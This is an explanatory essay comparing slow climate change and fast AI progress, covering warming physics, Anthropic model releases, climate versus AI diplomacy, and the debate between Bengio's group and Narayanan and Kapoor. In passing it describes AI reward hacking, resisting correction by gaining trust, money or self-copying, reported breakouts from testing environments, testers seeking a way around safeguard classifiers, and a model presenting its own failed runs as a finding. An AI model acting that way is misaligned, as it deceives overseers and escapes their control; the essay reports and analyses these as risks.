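# Slow climate change and fast AI progress: what the difference in speed does to the comparison

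## How fast the climate, AI and their politics have moved

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth caused by people's emissions of greenhouse gases, above all carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought. Since about 2022 the term has mostly meant large models that write, program and carry out tasks on a computer. People who argue about AI policy often compare the two. Both could do harm on a world scale, and both result from activities that firms and governments have strong reasons to continue. But AI is advancing much faster than the climate is changing, and people disagree about how that affects the comparison.

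### Why warming is slow

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight in and absorbs part of the heat that the Earth radiates towards space. With more of it in the air, the planet loses less heat than it receives and warms until the two balance again.

The climate changes slowly, partly because carbon dioxide accumulates. Oceans and plants take up about half of each year's emissions. The rest stays in the air, much of it for centuries and some for thousands of years, so any one year's emissions add little to a large stock. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the concentration in 2025 at 425.6 parts per million, 15.6 more than in 2019. Before industrialisation it was about 280. The warming that carbon dioxide causes rises almost in a straight line with the total people have emitted so far, by about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. The world now emits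 about 42 billion tonnes a year, so a full year of global emissions adds just under 0.02 °C.

The ocean adds a further delay. Water takes a lot of heat to warm, and the top three metres or so of the sea can store as much heat as the whole atmosphere. Between 1971 and 2018, about 91% of the extra heat went into the ocean and only 1% into the air. The upper layer of the sea responds within years, but currents and mixing carry heat into the depths over decades and centuries, and the surface cannot warm fully while the deep water is still absorbing heat. That process is far from over. Forster and colleagues estimate that from 2013 to 2025 the planet took in 1.12 watts per square metre more than it gave off.

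Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C above the 1850–1900 average in 2025. It is rising by 0.27 °C per decade, with a likely range of 0.2 to 0.4 °C. Carbon dioxide accounts for most of that rise. Other greenhouse gases add to it, as does the decline in sulphur pollution, which reflects sunlight. At the present rate, warming will reach 1.5 °C around 2030.

A warming trend of 0.027 °C a year is hard to see from one year to the next. For example, 2025 was 0.12 °C cooler than 2024, a drop larger than four years of warming at that rate. Warming is slow compared with a government's term of office, and its path is fairly predictable from physics. But it is faster than the warming after the last ice age, when the planet took roughly ten thousand years to warm by 5 or 6 °C, and the current rate matches the highest in the instrumental record.

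### What a frontier model is, and how often a new one appears

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The network repeatedly predicts the next token, or word fragment, in an enormous body of text. After each round, the training software adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions slightly. This stage, called pretraining, uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers and on tasks that a person or program can grade, which teaches it to follow instructions and work through long jobs.

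Developers then test the model and release it, often in stages. When Anthropic, an American developer, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used separate AI systems called classifiers to screen requests. If a request touches on hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards and found none, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. A small group of organisations that defend computer networks received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted.

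Anthropic's 2026 releases give an idea of the pace. These are four of them:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Invited organisations only | More than $20 / more than $100 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | General public, with safeguards | $10 / $50 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | General public, with safeguards | $4 / $20 |
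| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | General public, with safeguards | $8 / $40 |

Other releases came in between, including Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 followed over the summer. That makes at least eight releases in about seven months. Opus 5 was trained on data up to May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and it had a successor by late September. At the current rate of warming, global temperature rose by about 0.016 °C over the same seven months.

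A count of releases is a rough gauge of progress because developers choose their own version numbers and release dates, and the four models in the table did not all advance in the same way. Underlying ability changed little between April and June. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. But access changed a great deal. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company had at first considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model, then released a public version less than three months later.

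In September the main change was a lower price. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes that model as level with Fable 5.1 on most work. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it outperformed Fable 5.1, then only a few weeks old, at a price 60% lower. The November model again brought gains in ability. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, during testing, the model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

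All of this concerns capability, which is what an AI model can do when tested. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across firms, governments and households, and it can lag far behind capability. In April, Mythos Preview was very capable but had almost no diffusion, because only invited organisations could use it. Even a public model spreads unevenly. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 took one day to make a change to its 50-million-line codebase that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. This is good evidence of what the model can do for a software company with skilled engineers and early access, but it doesn't show how many other firms have handed over such work or reorganised their staff and procedures around it.

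### Two political timelines

International climate politics is usually said to have begun with the first World Climate Conference in Geneva in 1979, where scientists urged governments to foresee and prevent harmful human changes to the climate. In 1988 two United Nations bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments. A framework convention in 1992 set a common aim but no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required cuts, but only from industrial countries, and it did not take effect until 2005. In Paris in 2015 nearly every country agreed to set its own target.

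Since 2022, events in AI politics have come closer together. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 leading figures in the field signed a statement that ranked the threat of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was among them (Milmo, 2023, *Hope or horror?*). President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and days later Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held a global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

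The two sequences line up roughly like this:

| Step | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First major intergovernmental meeting on the danger | 1979, Geneva | 2023, Bletchley Park |
| Regular scientific assessment for governments | 1988, IPCC founded | 2025, first International AI Safety Report; UN scientific panel created |
| First treaty | 1992, framework convention | 2024, Council of Europe convention opened for signature |
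| Binding international limits on the cause | 1997, Kyoto Protocol | None |
| Near-universal agreement with national targets | 2015, Paris Agreement | None |

By this count, AI politics took about two years to get as far as climate politics did in thirteen, then stopped short of the harder steps. The starting dates make AI politics look somewhat faster than it was, because the European Commission had proposed its AI law in April 2021, well before ChatGPT. AI policy also had models to copy, including the IPCC, whose founders had to work out much of its design as they went.

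A climate agreement does not guarantee that emissions will fall. Greenhouse gas emissions averaged the equivalent of 31.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the 1970s and 54.6 billion in the decade to 2024. Forster and colleagues find evidence that the growth of carbon dioxide emissions is slowing, but total greenhouse gas emissions rose through every date in the climate column.

### Three speeds

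Arguments about "the speed of AI" or "the speed of climate change" often mix up three speeds. The first is the speed of the process itself, which is how quickly the temperature rises or AI capability grows. The second is how quickly society feels the effects, such as failed harvests and flooded towns from climate change, or lost jobs, new medicines and cyberattacks from AI. The third is the speed of the political response.

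A change and its effects can move at different speeds. Warming is gradual, but a heatwave arrives within days, and the yearly number of days with marine heatwaves more than tripled between 1991 and 2025. With AI the effects may be slower than the change itself, if capability grows in months and most workplaces change over years. The size of that lag is one of the main points in dispute.

The speed of political responses varies just as much within each field. When strict limits on sulphur in ships' fuel took effect in January 2020, sulphur dioxide emissions from international shipping fell from 10.4 million tonnes to 2.0 million in a single year. (The rule was meant to clean the air, and it slightly increased warming.) In AI, the quickest response so far came from an executive branch. Anthropic had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months of their launch, which *Claude Fable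 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes to US government directives. Access was later restored. A government can evidently act on AI about as fast as companies release models when it wants to stop a particular product and has power over the company, but writing general rules takes longer.

### Where the comparison came from

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) made an early comparison of the speed of the two processes in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a reply to people who dismiss the dangers of advanced AI. Yampolskiy likened them to people whose denial of climate change had delayed government action, but thought AI might leave less room for error. "Takeoff" is the passage from AI with general, human-like ability to AI far beyond any human. A soft takeoff lasts years or longer, and a hard takeoff is very quick. Yampolskiy compared climate change to a soft takeoff,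 as a rise of a few degrees over a hundred years. The equivalent of a hard takeoff would be a rise of 100 degrees in a week.

The first figure is sound, since 0.27 °C per decade comes to 2.7 °C in a century. The second is nearly 200,000 times the present rate of warming. Yampolskiy uses it to illustrate a scenario and did not derive it from any measurement of AI. According to the paper, nobody knows how fast a takeoff would be, but it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. The image does show why a response that copes with gradual change might be useless against sudden change.

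Hassabis made a different comparison, about the political response, in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. In an interview reported by Milmo (2023) in the Guardian's *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, he said the world had taken too long to coordinate on climate and was living with the consequences. "We can't afford the same delay with AI," he said. In the longer extract in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, he proposed that governments begin with a scientific body like the IPCC, add an international AI safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, and perhaps one day create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* notes that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had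 also recently called for an IPCC-like body.

Hassabis wanted to avoid the delay of climate politics, yet he recommended starting where climate politics did, with a body like the IPCC, which was founded 27 years before the Paris Agreement. He did add that no existing model of regulation was "directly applicable" to AI, and he thought that the systems of 2023 posed no such risk, though the next few generations might.

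Four views have since formed about what the difference in speed means. One is that AI leaves no time for the sequence of scientific assessment, treaty and national law that climate policy went through. Others reply that AI's effects on society will also take decades, because new technology spreads slowly even when its capabilities improve quickly. A third group thinks that the main lessons of climate politics, such as the harm caused by delay, hold at any speed. A fourth argues that companies and governments decide how fast to build AI, so its pace is not fixed.

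## The case that AI leaves no time for a climate-style response

The view that AI leaves no time for a climate-style response appears in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short article in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024). The article says that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, but that "for AI, decades could be too long." Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early research on the neural networks behind today's models. Their 23 co-authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and computer scientists from China, Europe and North America.

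The article mentions climate change only in that sentence, but the rest of it explains why a climate-style response would come too late.

### Why preparation would have to come before proof

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI could outperform people across many critical fields "within the current decade or the next". They did not claim to know when this would happen, but said the world had to take the possibility seriously. Each year, spending on training the leading models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training methods 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates give roughly a tenfold annual increase in the effective computing behind the largest models. Their range ends in 2039, fifteen years after they wrote, whereas governments took 23 years to get from the first climate treaty to the Paris Agreement.

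Some of the harms might also be permanent. Developers train AI systems with a reward signal, a score for good behaviour that captures only part of what they want. A system may learn to pursue the literal score, or behave well in training but badly in situations that training never covered. If such a system could act on its own, it might resist correction by winning people's trust, acquiring money or copying itself across servers as computer worms do. People could also hand over control without a struggle. Once AI is faster and cheaper than employees, a company that pays people to check its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and armies and governments face similar pressure.

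Under the Paris Agreement, countries submit new targets every five years, so a government can replace a weak target with a stronger one, although the weak target allows extra warming in the meantime. After a loss of control over AI, governments might not get another chance to strengthen their policies.

In 2024 Bengio and colleagues described the autonomy of AI systems as limited. Since then models have begun to work alone for many hours. OpenAI and Anthropic have also announced that some of their models broke out of testing environments, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Those incidents resemble the early part of the mechanism that Bengio and colleagues describe. But the companies detected and disclosed the incidents, and a permanent loss of control remains a prediction.

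Waiting for proof is risky if the warning time is short and the harm permanent. Bengio and colleagues argue that being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too early, which is the reasoning behind insurance. Suppose a catastrophe would cost *D* and has probability *p*, and preparation that costs *C* would remove a share *r* of that probability. Preparing is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *D* is greater than *C*, so a very large *D* can justify it even when *p* is small.

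But the sum also depends on *C*. If the danger never came, a ban or a long delay would still have held back the medical and economic gains that the authors also expect from AI. They propose to keep *C* low by making the burdensome rules conditional.

### Rules that wait for a capability

Bengio and colleagues want governments to adopt policies in advance that take effect automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones. Strict requirements would apply at once if AI advances quickly and relax if progress slows.

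As a hypothetical example, a law might set as its milestone the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Developers whose models fell short of it would only have to register them and report incidents. Once a model reached it, the developer would have to secure the model against theft by foreign states and restrict who could use it, and the legislature would not need to act again. The paper also calls for governments to have the power to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, limit their role in society and halt work on them until adequate protections exist.

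The Kyoto Protocol set a 2012 deadline for its emissions cuts. Fixed dates suit a process as predictable as warming, but a dated rule for AI could take effect years too early or too late. The rule could instead take effect when AI reaches a set capability, which is also easier to agree on, at least in principle. Someone who expects a breakthrough next year and someone who expects slow progress can accept the same law, because the latter doesn't expect its strict part to apply for a long time.

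Regulators would have to notice when a model reaches the milestone, and the authors acknowledge that this is hard. Tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that fails a task in one setting may manage it in another, or after further training, and developers have often discovered capabilities only after release. The authors therefore want large safety margins.

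They would also put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to present a safety case. This is a structured argument that a system will stay within acceptable limits, built from claims that evidence could refute. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already write safety cases. A safety case also provides some of the relaxation the authors promise, since it is easier to write for a weak system than for a strong one.

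A trigger saves time only once the law exists. Legislators still have to agree on milestones and penalties before a disaster has persuaded them of the need, so a trigger only moves the problem of acting before proof to an earlier date. To cover the time until such a law passes, Bengio and colleagues asked the major AI companies for "if-then" commitments, in which each company would say which capabilities it regards as red lines and what it would do on finding one. Companies can make these commitments quickly because they are voluntary, but critics object to them for the same reason. Global Issues reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter in September 2026.

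### Twenty-one conferences

Bengio and colleagues say little about why international institutions are slow. The policy analyst Perlo addressed this question in *After Paris* (2025), days after the third AI summit, which France and India chaired in Paris in February 2025. He compared the AI summits with the climate conferences known as COPs (Conferences of the Parties). The first COP met in Berlin in 1995. It took until the twenty-first to produce the Paris Agreement, whose central promises to cut emissions were still not binding.

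Perlo thinks the early COPs got one thing right by acting before the science was settled. By his account, a very strong consensus that people were causing warming existed only by 2001, but countries in Berlin had already rejected earlier efforts as inadequate. AI experts are similarly divided today. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by 96 of them, noted that some thought large-scale harm was decades away and others thought it could come within a few years. Perlo wants governments to start talks on binding agreements despite this disagreement, and to draft text they can use if severe risks become real.

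He also raises an objection to his own comparison. Perhaps climate diplomacy was slow because warming was slow, in which case a faster danger would bring a faster response.

The better part of Perlo's answer is his brief remark that the climate agreements are still far too weak to prevent warming. Diplomacy may have kept up with the visible effects of warming, but it fell far behind the emissions causing it. Warming depends on total past emissions, so the time to act was while the carbon was going into the air, well before most of the damage showed. Twenty years of emissions at today's rate add nearly 0.4 °C, and a later treaty can't easily reverse that.

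His main reply is less convincing. He points out that the Paris AI summit moved away from binding agreements and that the United States and Britain did not sign even its weak declaration. He concludes that international governance does not move as quickly as AI will. But this mostly repeats the claim in dispute. It describes how governments behaved in early 2025, when most of the feared harms were still in the future, and someone who believes that governments speed up under pressure could accept all of it.

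Later events give that person some support. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than a year later. Assessment has evidently become faster, though the panel cannot bind anyone.

Perlo's own history contains a stronger answer to the objection than either of the two he gives. Negotiators needed only two years to get from Berlin to the Kyoto Protocol. Much of the trouble came afterwards, when the United States declined to ratify a treaty that required no cuts from China. The two countries disagreed about who should bear the cost, and faster warming would not obviously have settled that. They also lead in AI, and Perlo notes that their rivalry there involves national security as well. The divide between them is widening,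 according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

This history also weakens the case for Perlo's proposal to have a draft ready, because Kyoto had a finished text and still failed to stem global emissions. But an agreement on frontier models might need far fewer countries to sign than a climate agreement does. Perlo observes that a few countries, mainly the United States and China, control the most advanced computing, whereas greenhouse gases come from everywhere.

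A draft might be most useful after a shock. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Governments that already had a draft could then save months or years. But Bengio and colleagues most fear a crisis from which people could not recover. A crisis would help only if it were bad enough to frighten governments but left them able to act.

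### Officials and former leaders in 2026

By the summer of 2026, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres was making much the same case. He launched the panel's preliminary report with Bengio, one of its two chairs. "Do not wait," he told governments, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes the panel's finding that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt".

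Guterres gave a reason for haste that does not depend on a catastrophe. The further AI advances without shared rules, he said, the less say governments and people will have in the outcome. In a Geneva speech five days later, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he explained that a handful of companies and countries hold the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems, and that the longer others wait, the more entrenched that concentration becomes. A government that joins late would therefore have less to bargain with. He also warned that some lines, once crossed, "cannot be uncrossed", and said the door to setting terms "is still open" but "will not stay open long".

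Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that in September the UN chief named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats. He asked for a shared understanding of when more powerful systems need stronger safeguards, which is close to the idea of a capability trigger. He also said voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated and nobody could verify them. Türk, the UN rights chief, was blunter, telling the Human Rights Council that everyone acknowledges the need for rules, "but where is the action?" He said delay benefits only the big technology companies, their owners and their enablers, according to AFP's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026).

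In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, an essay in TIME, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson was president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Infectious diseases are a useful comparison because an epidemic can cross the world in weeks. If international cooperation has worked against fast dangers, the climate record alone can't show that cooperation is always too slow. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Robinson had already called for binding global rules, according to *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*.

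These statements are evidence of support among officials, but they do not show whether or when AI will cause the harms in question. Not all leaders agree, either. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reported that US President Donald Trump had just played down the risk when Guterres spoke in September. Trump's view matters because several of the leading developers are American.

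The UN's timetable is also slow by the standards its Secretary-General has set. The panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), and the Global Dialogue that opened in Geneva will meet again that year in New York. The climate conferences are also held yearly. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, welcomed the September calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions.

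### How quickly capability must turn into effects

A response that takes decades would be too slow only if AI improves quickly and its effects on the world follow quickly. Bengio and colleagues expect that they will. They write that more capable systems have larger impacts, and they foresee a "massive increase" in AI's deployment as it matches and overtakes workers in ability and cost. They do not estimate how long this increase would take.

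Guterres said in Geneva that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two. That is very fast, but AI spread over the internet, largely on devices that people already owned. A count of users also doesn't distinguish a person who asks a chatbot for recipes from a company that has reorganised its work around AI. People who expect slow diffusion dispute that this kind of reorganisation will spread nearly as fast.

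Some harms on the list depend on diffusion more than others. AI can replace workers on a large scale, or gradually take over decisions from them, only if many organisations change how they operate. An attack on computer networks needs only one group with access to a capable model, and a system that escaped its developer's control might do harm without having any customers. Someone could therefore expect AI to take decades to change the economy and still think that governments have only a few years to prepare for an attack or an escape. That position requires the narrower assumption that one user or one system could do very great damage before anyone stopped it.

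## The case that AI's effects will also take decades

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed most of society but took decades to do so. "Normal" here means that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects, however large, will depend on how firms, governments and households adopt it. They call this view their median expectation and attach no probabilities to it.

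If AI's effects also take decades, AI and climate change are less different than they look. New models would still appear every few months, but they would affect society only as fast as people and organizations adopted them, which would leave years for laws, retraining and negotiation.

### From a new model to a changed workplace

The essay separates methods, applications and adoption. In an example from a review on the legal site Jotwell, a new language model is a method, and a legal research tool that runs on it is an application. Adoption comes when law firms take up the tool on a large scale. Methods can improve within months, but products take longer to build and organisations take longest to change. The economic and social effects follow adoption, so they can arrive no faster than the slowest of these steps.

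In a 2025 World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan split adoption into two stages and named what slows each of the resulting four:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests for AI) | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Models that can do a task often can't do it reliably |
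| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn; safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Safety concerns delay adoption most where mistakes have serious consequences. A doctor who let a chatbot choose a treatment would risk being sued for malpractice and breaking professional rules, and regulators decide which software can be used as a medical device.

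The need to learn from use causes another delay. Narayanan thinks developers have already got most of what they can from internet text, so AI now has to learn by doing. But a system gains experience of a job only once people let it do the job, so slow adoption also slows improvements in the technology. Self-driving cars took decades partly because a company has to put a few cars on the road, study their failures and correct them before it can safely add more.

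The main historical example is the electrification of factories, where the large gains depended on organisational change. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Early buyers of electric motors often replaced only the engine, kept the shafts and gained little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor, laid out the factory in the order of production and retrained the workers. *AI as Normal Technology* puts the first factory motors in the 1880s and the gains in the 1920s. Those forty years are slightly longer than the time from the first World Climate Conference to the Paris Agreement.

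In one respect this makes AI easier to manage than the climate. Carbon dioxide in the air causes warming without any further decision, whereas many people have to make decisions before a new model changes a hospital or a bank. Each of those decisions is a chance to shape the result. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, conclude that policy should focus more on how people deploy AI than on how fast its capabilities grow.

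However, electricity may be a poor guide to AI. A motor could not help redesign the factory around it, whereas an AI agent can write much of the software that a company needs to use AI. Stripe's one-day change to its codebase is an example. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the remaining obstacles mostly lie outside the technology. For instance, lawyers on both sides of a case can use AI to produce more work without improving the outcome. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts many of their points about slow diffusion but denies that gradual effects would show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. That is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it matters less for the comparison with climate, which depends only on how long the effects take.

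### Many users, few hours

Adoption figures from 2025 depend heavily on whether the survey measures users or hours of use. Narayanan reported that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those numbers imply that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. That is a large benefit for the user, but it adds little to the whole economy when AI assists so few hours.

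The guide gives other examples of the same gap. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. António Guterres's figure of a billion AI users in two years also leaves out which AI tools people use and what they use them for.

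Radiology provides evidence over a longer period. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later co-wrote the *Science* article on extreme risks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, so automating the tasks need not eliminate the job. But radiology is heavily regulated, and it became a famous example because the forecast failed, so it may be a poor guide to what happens in translation or customer support.

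In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) accepted the argument that AI's economic effects would be slow. He pointed out that in May 2026 growth was still average, unemployment was below 5%, and pay and employment were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. These figures fit the thesis, but they also fit the simpler explanation that employers had little to adopt, because until that spring AI agents could complete very few whole projects to a professional standard.

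### Two tests on paid work

Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index to measure how far AI can automate real jobs. They work mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes the design. The index has 240 projects from the freelance market in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 each. An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the result meets the standard a client would expect of a professional, so an almost finished project counts as a failure.

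The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, by July 2026. Some of that rise may have come from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, which put the leading score at more than sixteen times its October 2025 level.

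This is an increase in capability, and the thesis does not require capability to grow slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in September 2025 that effects would be gradual even if capabilities advanced fast, and that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view. Their view is consistent, but it means that test scores alone can hardly ever count against it, though economic data could. Freelance work is a good place to look first, because a client who already hires strangers online can switch to AI without reorganising a company. If freelancers' earnings held up for years while AI could do much of their work, that would be strong evidence for the thesis.

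Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a different test using its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the same standards that Epoch uses for its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it.

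Some of the mistakes were serious. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read. The models generally did well on clearly defined work such as coding and worse on tasks that required judgement.

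*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Fable 5.2 could therefore complete two-fifths of the freelance projects and still fail as a member of Epoch's staff. This is probably partly because a freelance project comes with a brief and the necessary files, while an employee has to find the context and decide what matters. Epoch's test is also small, and it gets harder as models improve. For example, the October team dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

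Epoch now partly automates the charts in its daily work. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic effect has lagged because work that is two-thirds right still needs a person to check and repair it, and they expect people to hand over more tasks as models reach the full standard. If so, much of the delay comes from model quality and could disappear within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor also say unreliability slows adoption, but they expect slow organisations to hold back even AI that works well. A small group of AI researchers can change its habits faster than a hospital or a tax office, so Epoch's experience does not settle whether unreliable models or slow organisations cause more of the delay.

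### Harms that need no customers

Slow diffusion does not protect against harms that a single user can cause. Thompson accepted the thesis about jobs but rejected Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the dangers, citing cyberattacks and biological weapons. Replying that month in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They said their case on misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more and on how well society prepares, and had never depended on slow diffusion.

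They call this preparation resilience, which means spreading defences across society, for instance through faster software patching. The alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. They consider it brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear nonproliferation has required inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They think AI has no comparable chokepoint and that rival states can match the leading models within months. Epoch's figures support that timing. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier.

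Kapoor and Narayanan are also wary of what they call extraordinary government intervention. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, if it burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or if it bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They don't rule out such measures but want stronger reasons for them. They look more favourably on tests before release, which can give defenders time to prepare.

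Defenders need diffusion even though attackers do not, which weakens this answer. A hospital has to buy new security tools, install them and train its staff. If the thesis is right about how slowly organisations adopt technology, defences will arrive slowly too. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their own guide that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks. In the reply to Thompson, they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and they warn that without heavy investment governments will end up having to take harsher and less effective measures. So even they do not think governments have decades to prepare for misuse.

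Narayanan and Kapoor rely on limits outside an AI system, such as restrictions on what it can access, to stop it from escaping its developer's control. In 2025 they wrote that keeping AI under control this way did not seem particularly hard, even if nobody had solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with people's values.

### Agreement with the authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as the essay, describes AI that automates AI research and then far surpasses people within a few years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the two teams wrote together in November 2025, lists eleven points on which they agree. It grew out of a workshop that July, where three of the people involved, including Kapoor, looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find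 none.

The three *AI 2027* authors, Narayanan and Kapoor all use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Until it exists, they all expect AI to be a normal technology that spreads gradually. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon, because they think it would require long practice in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

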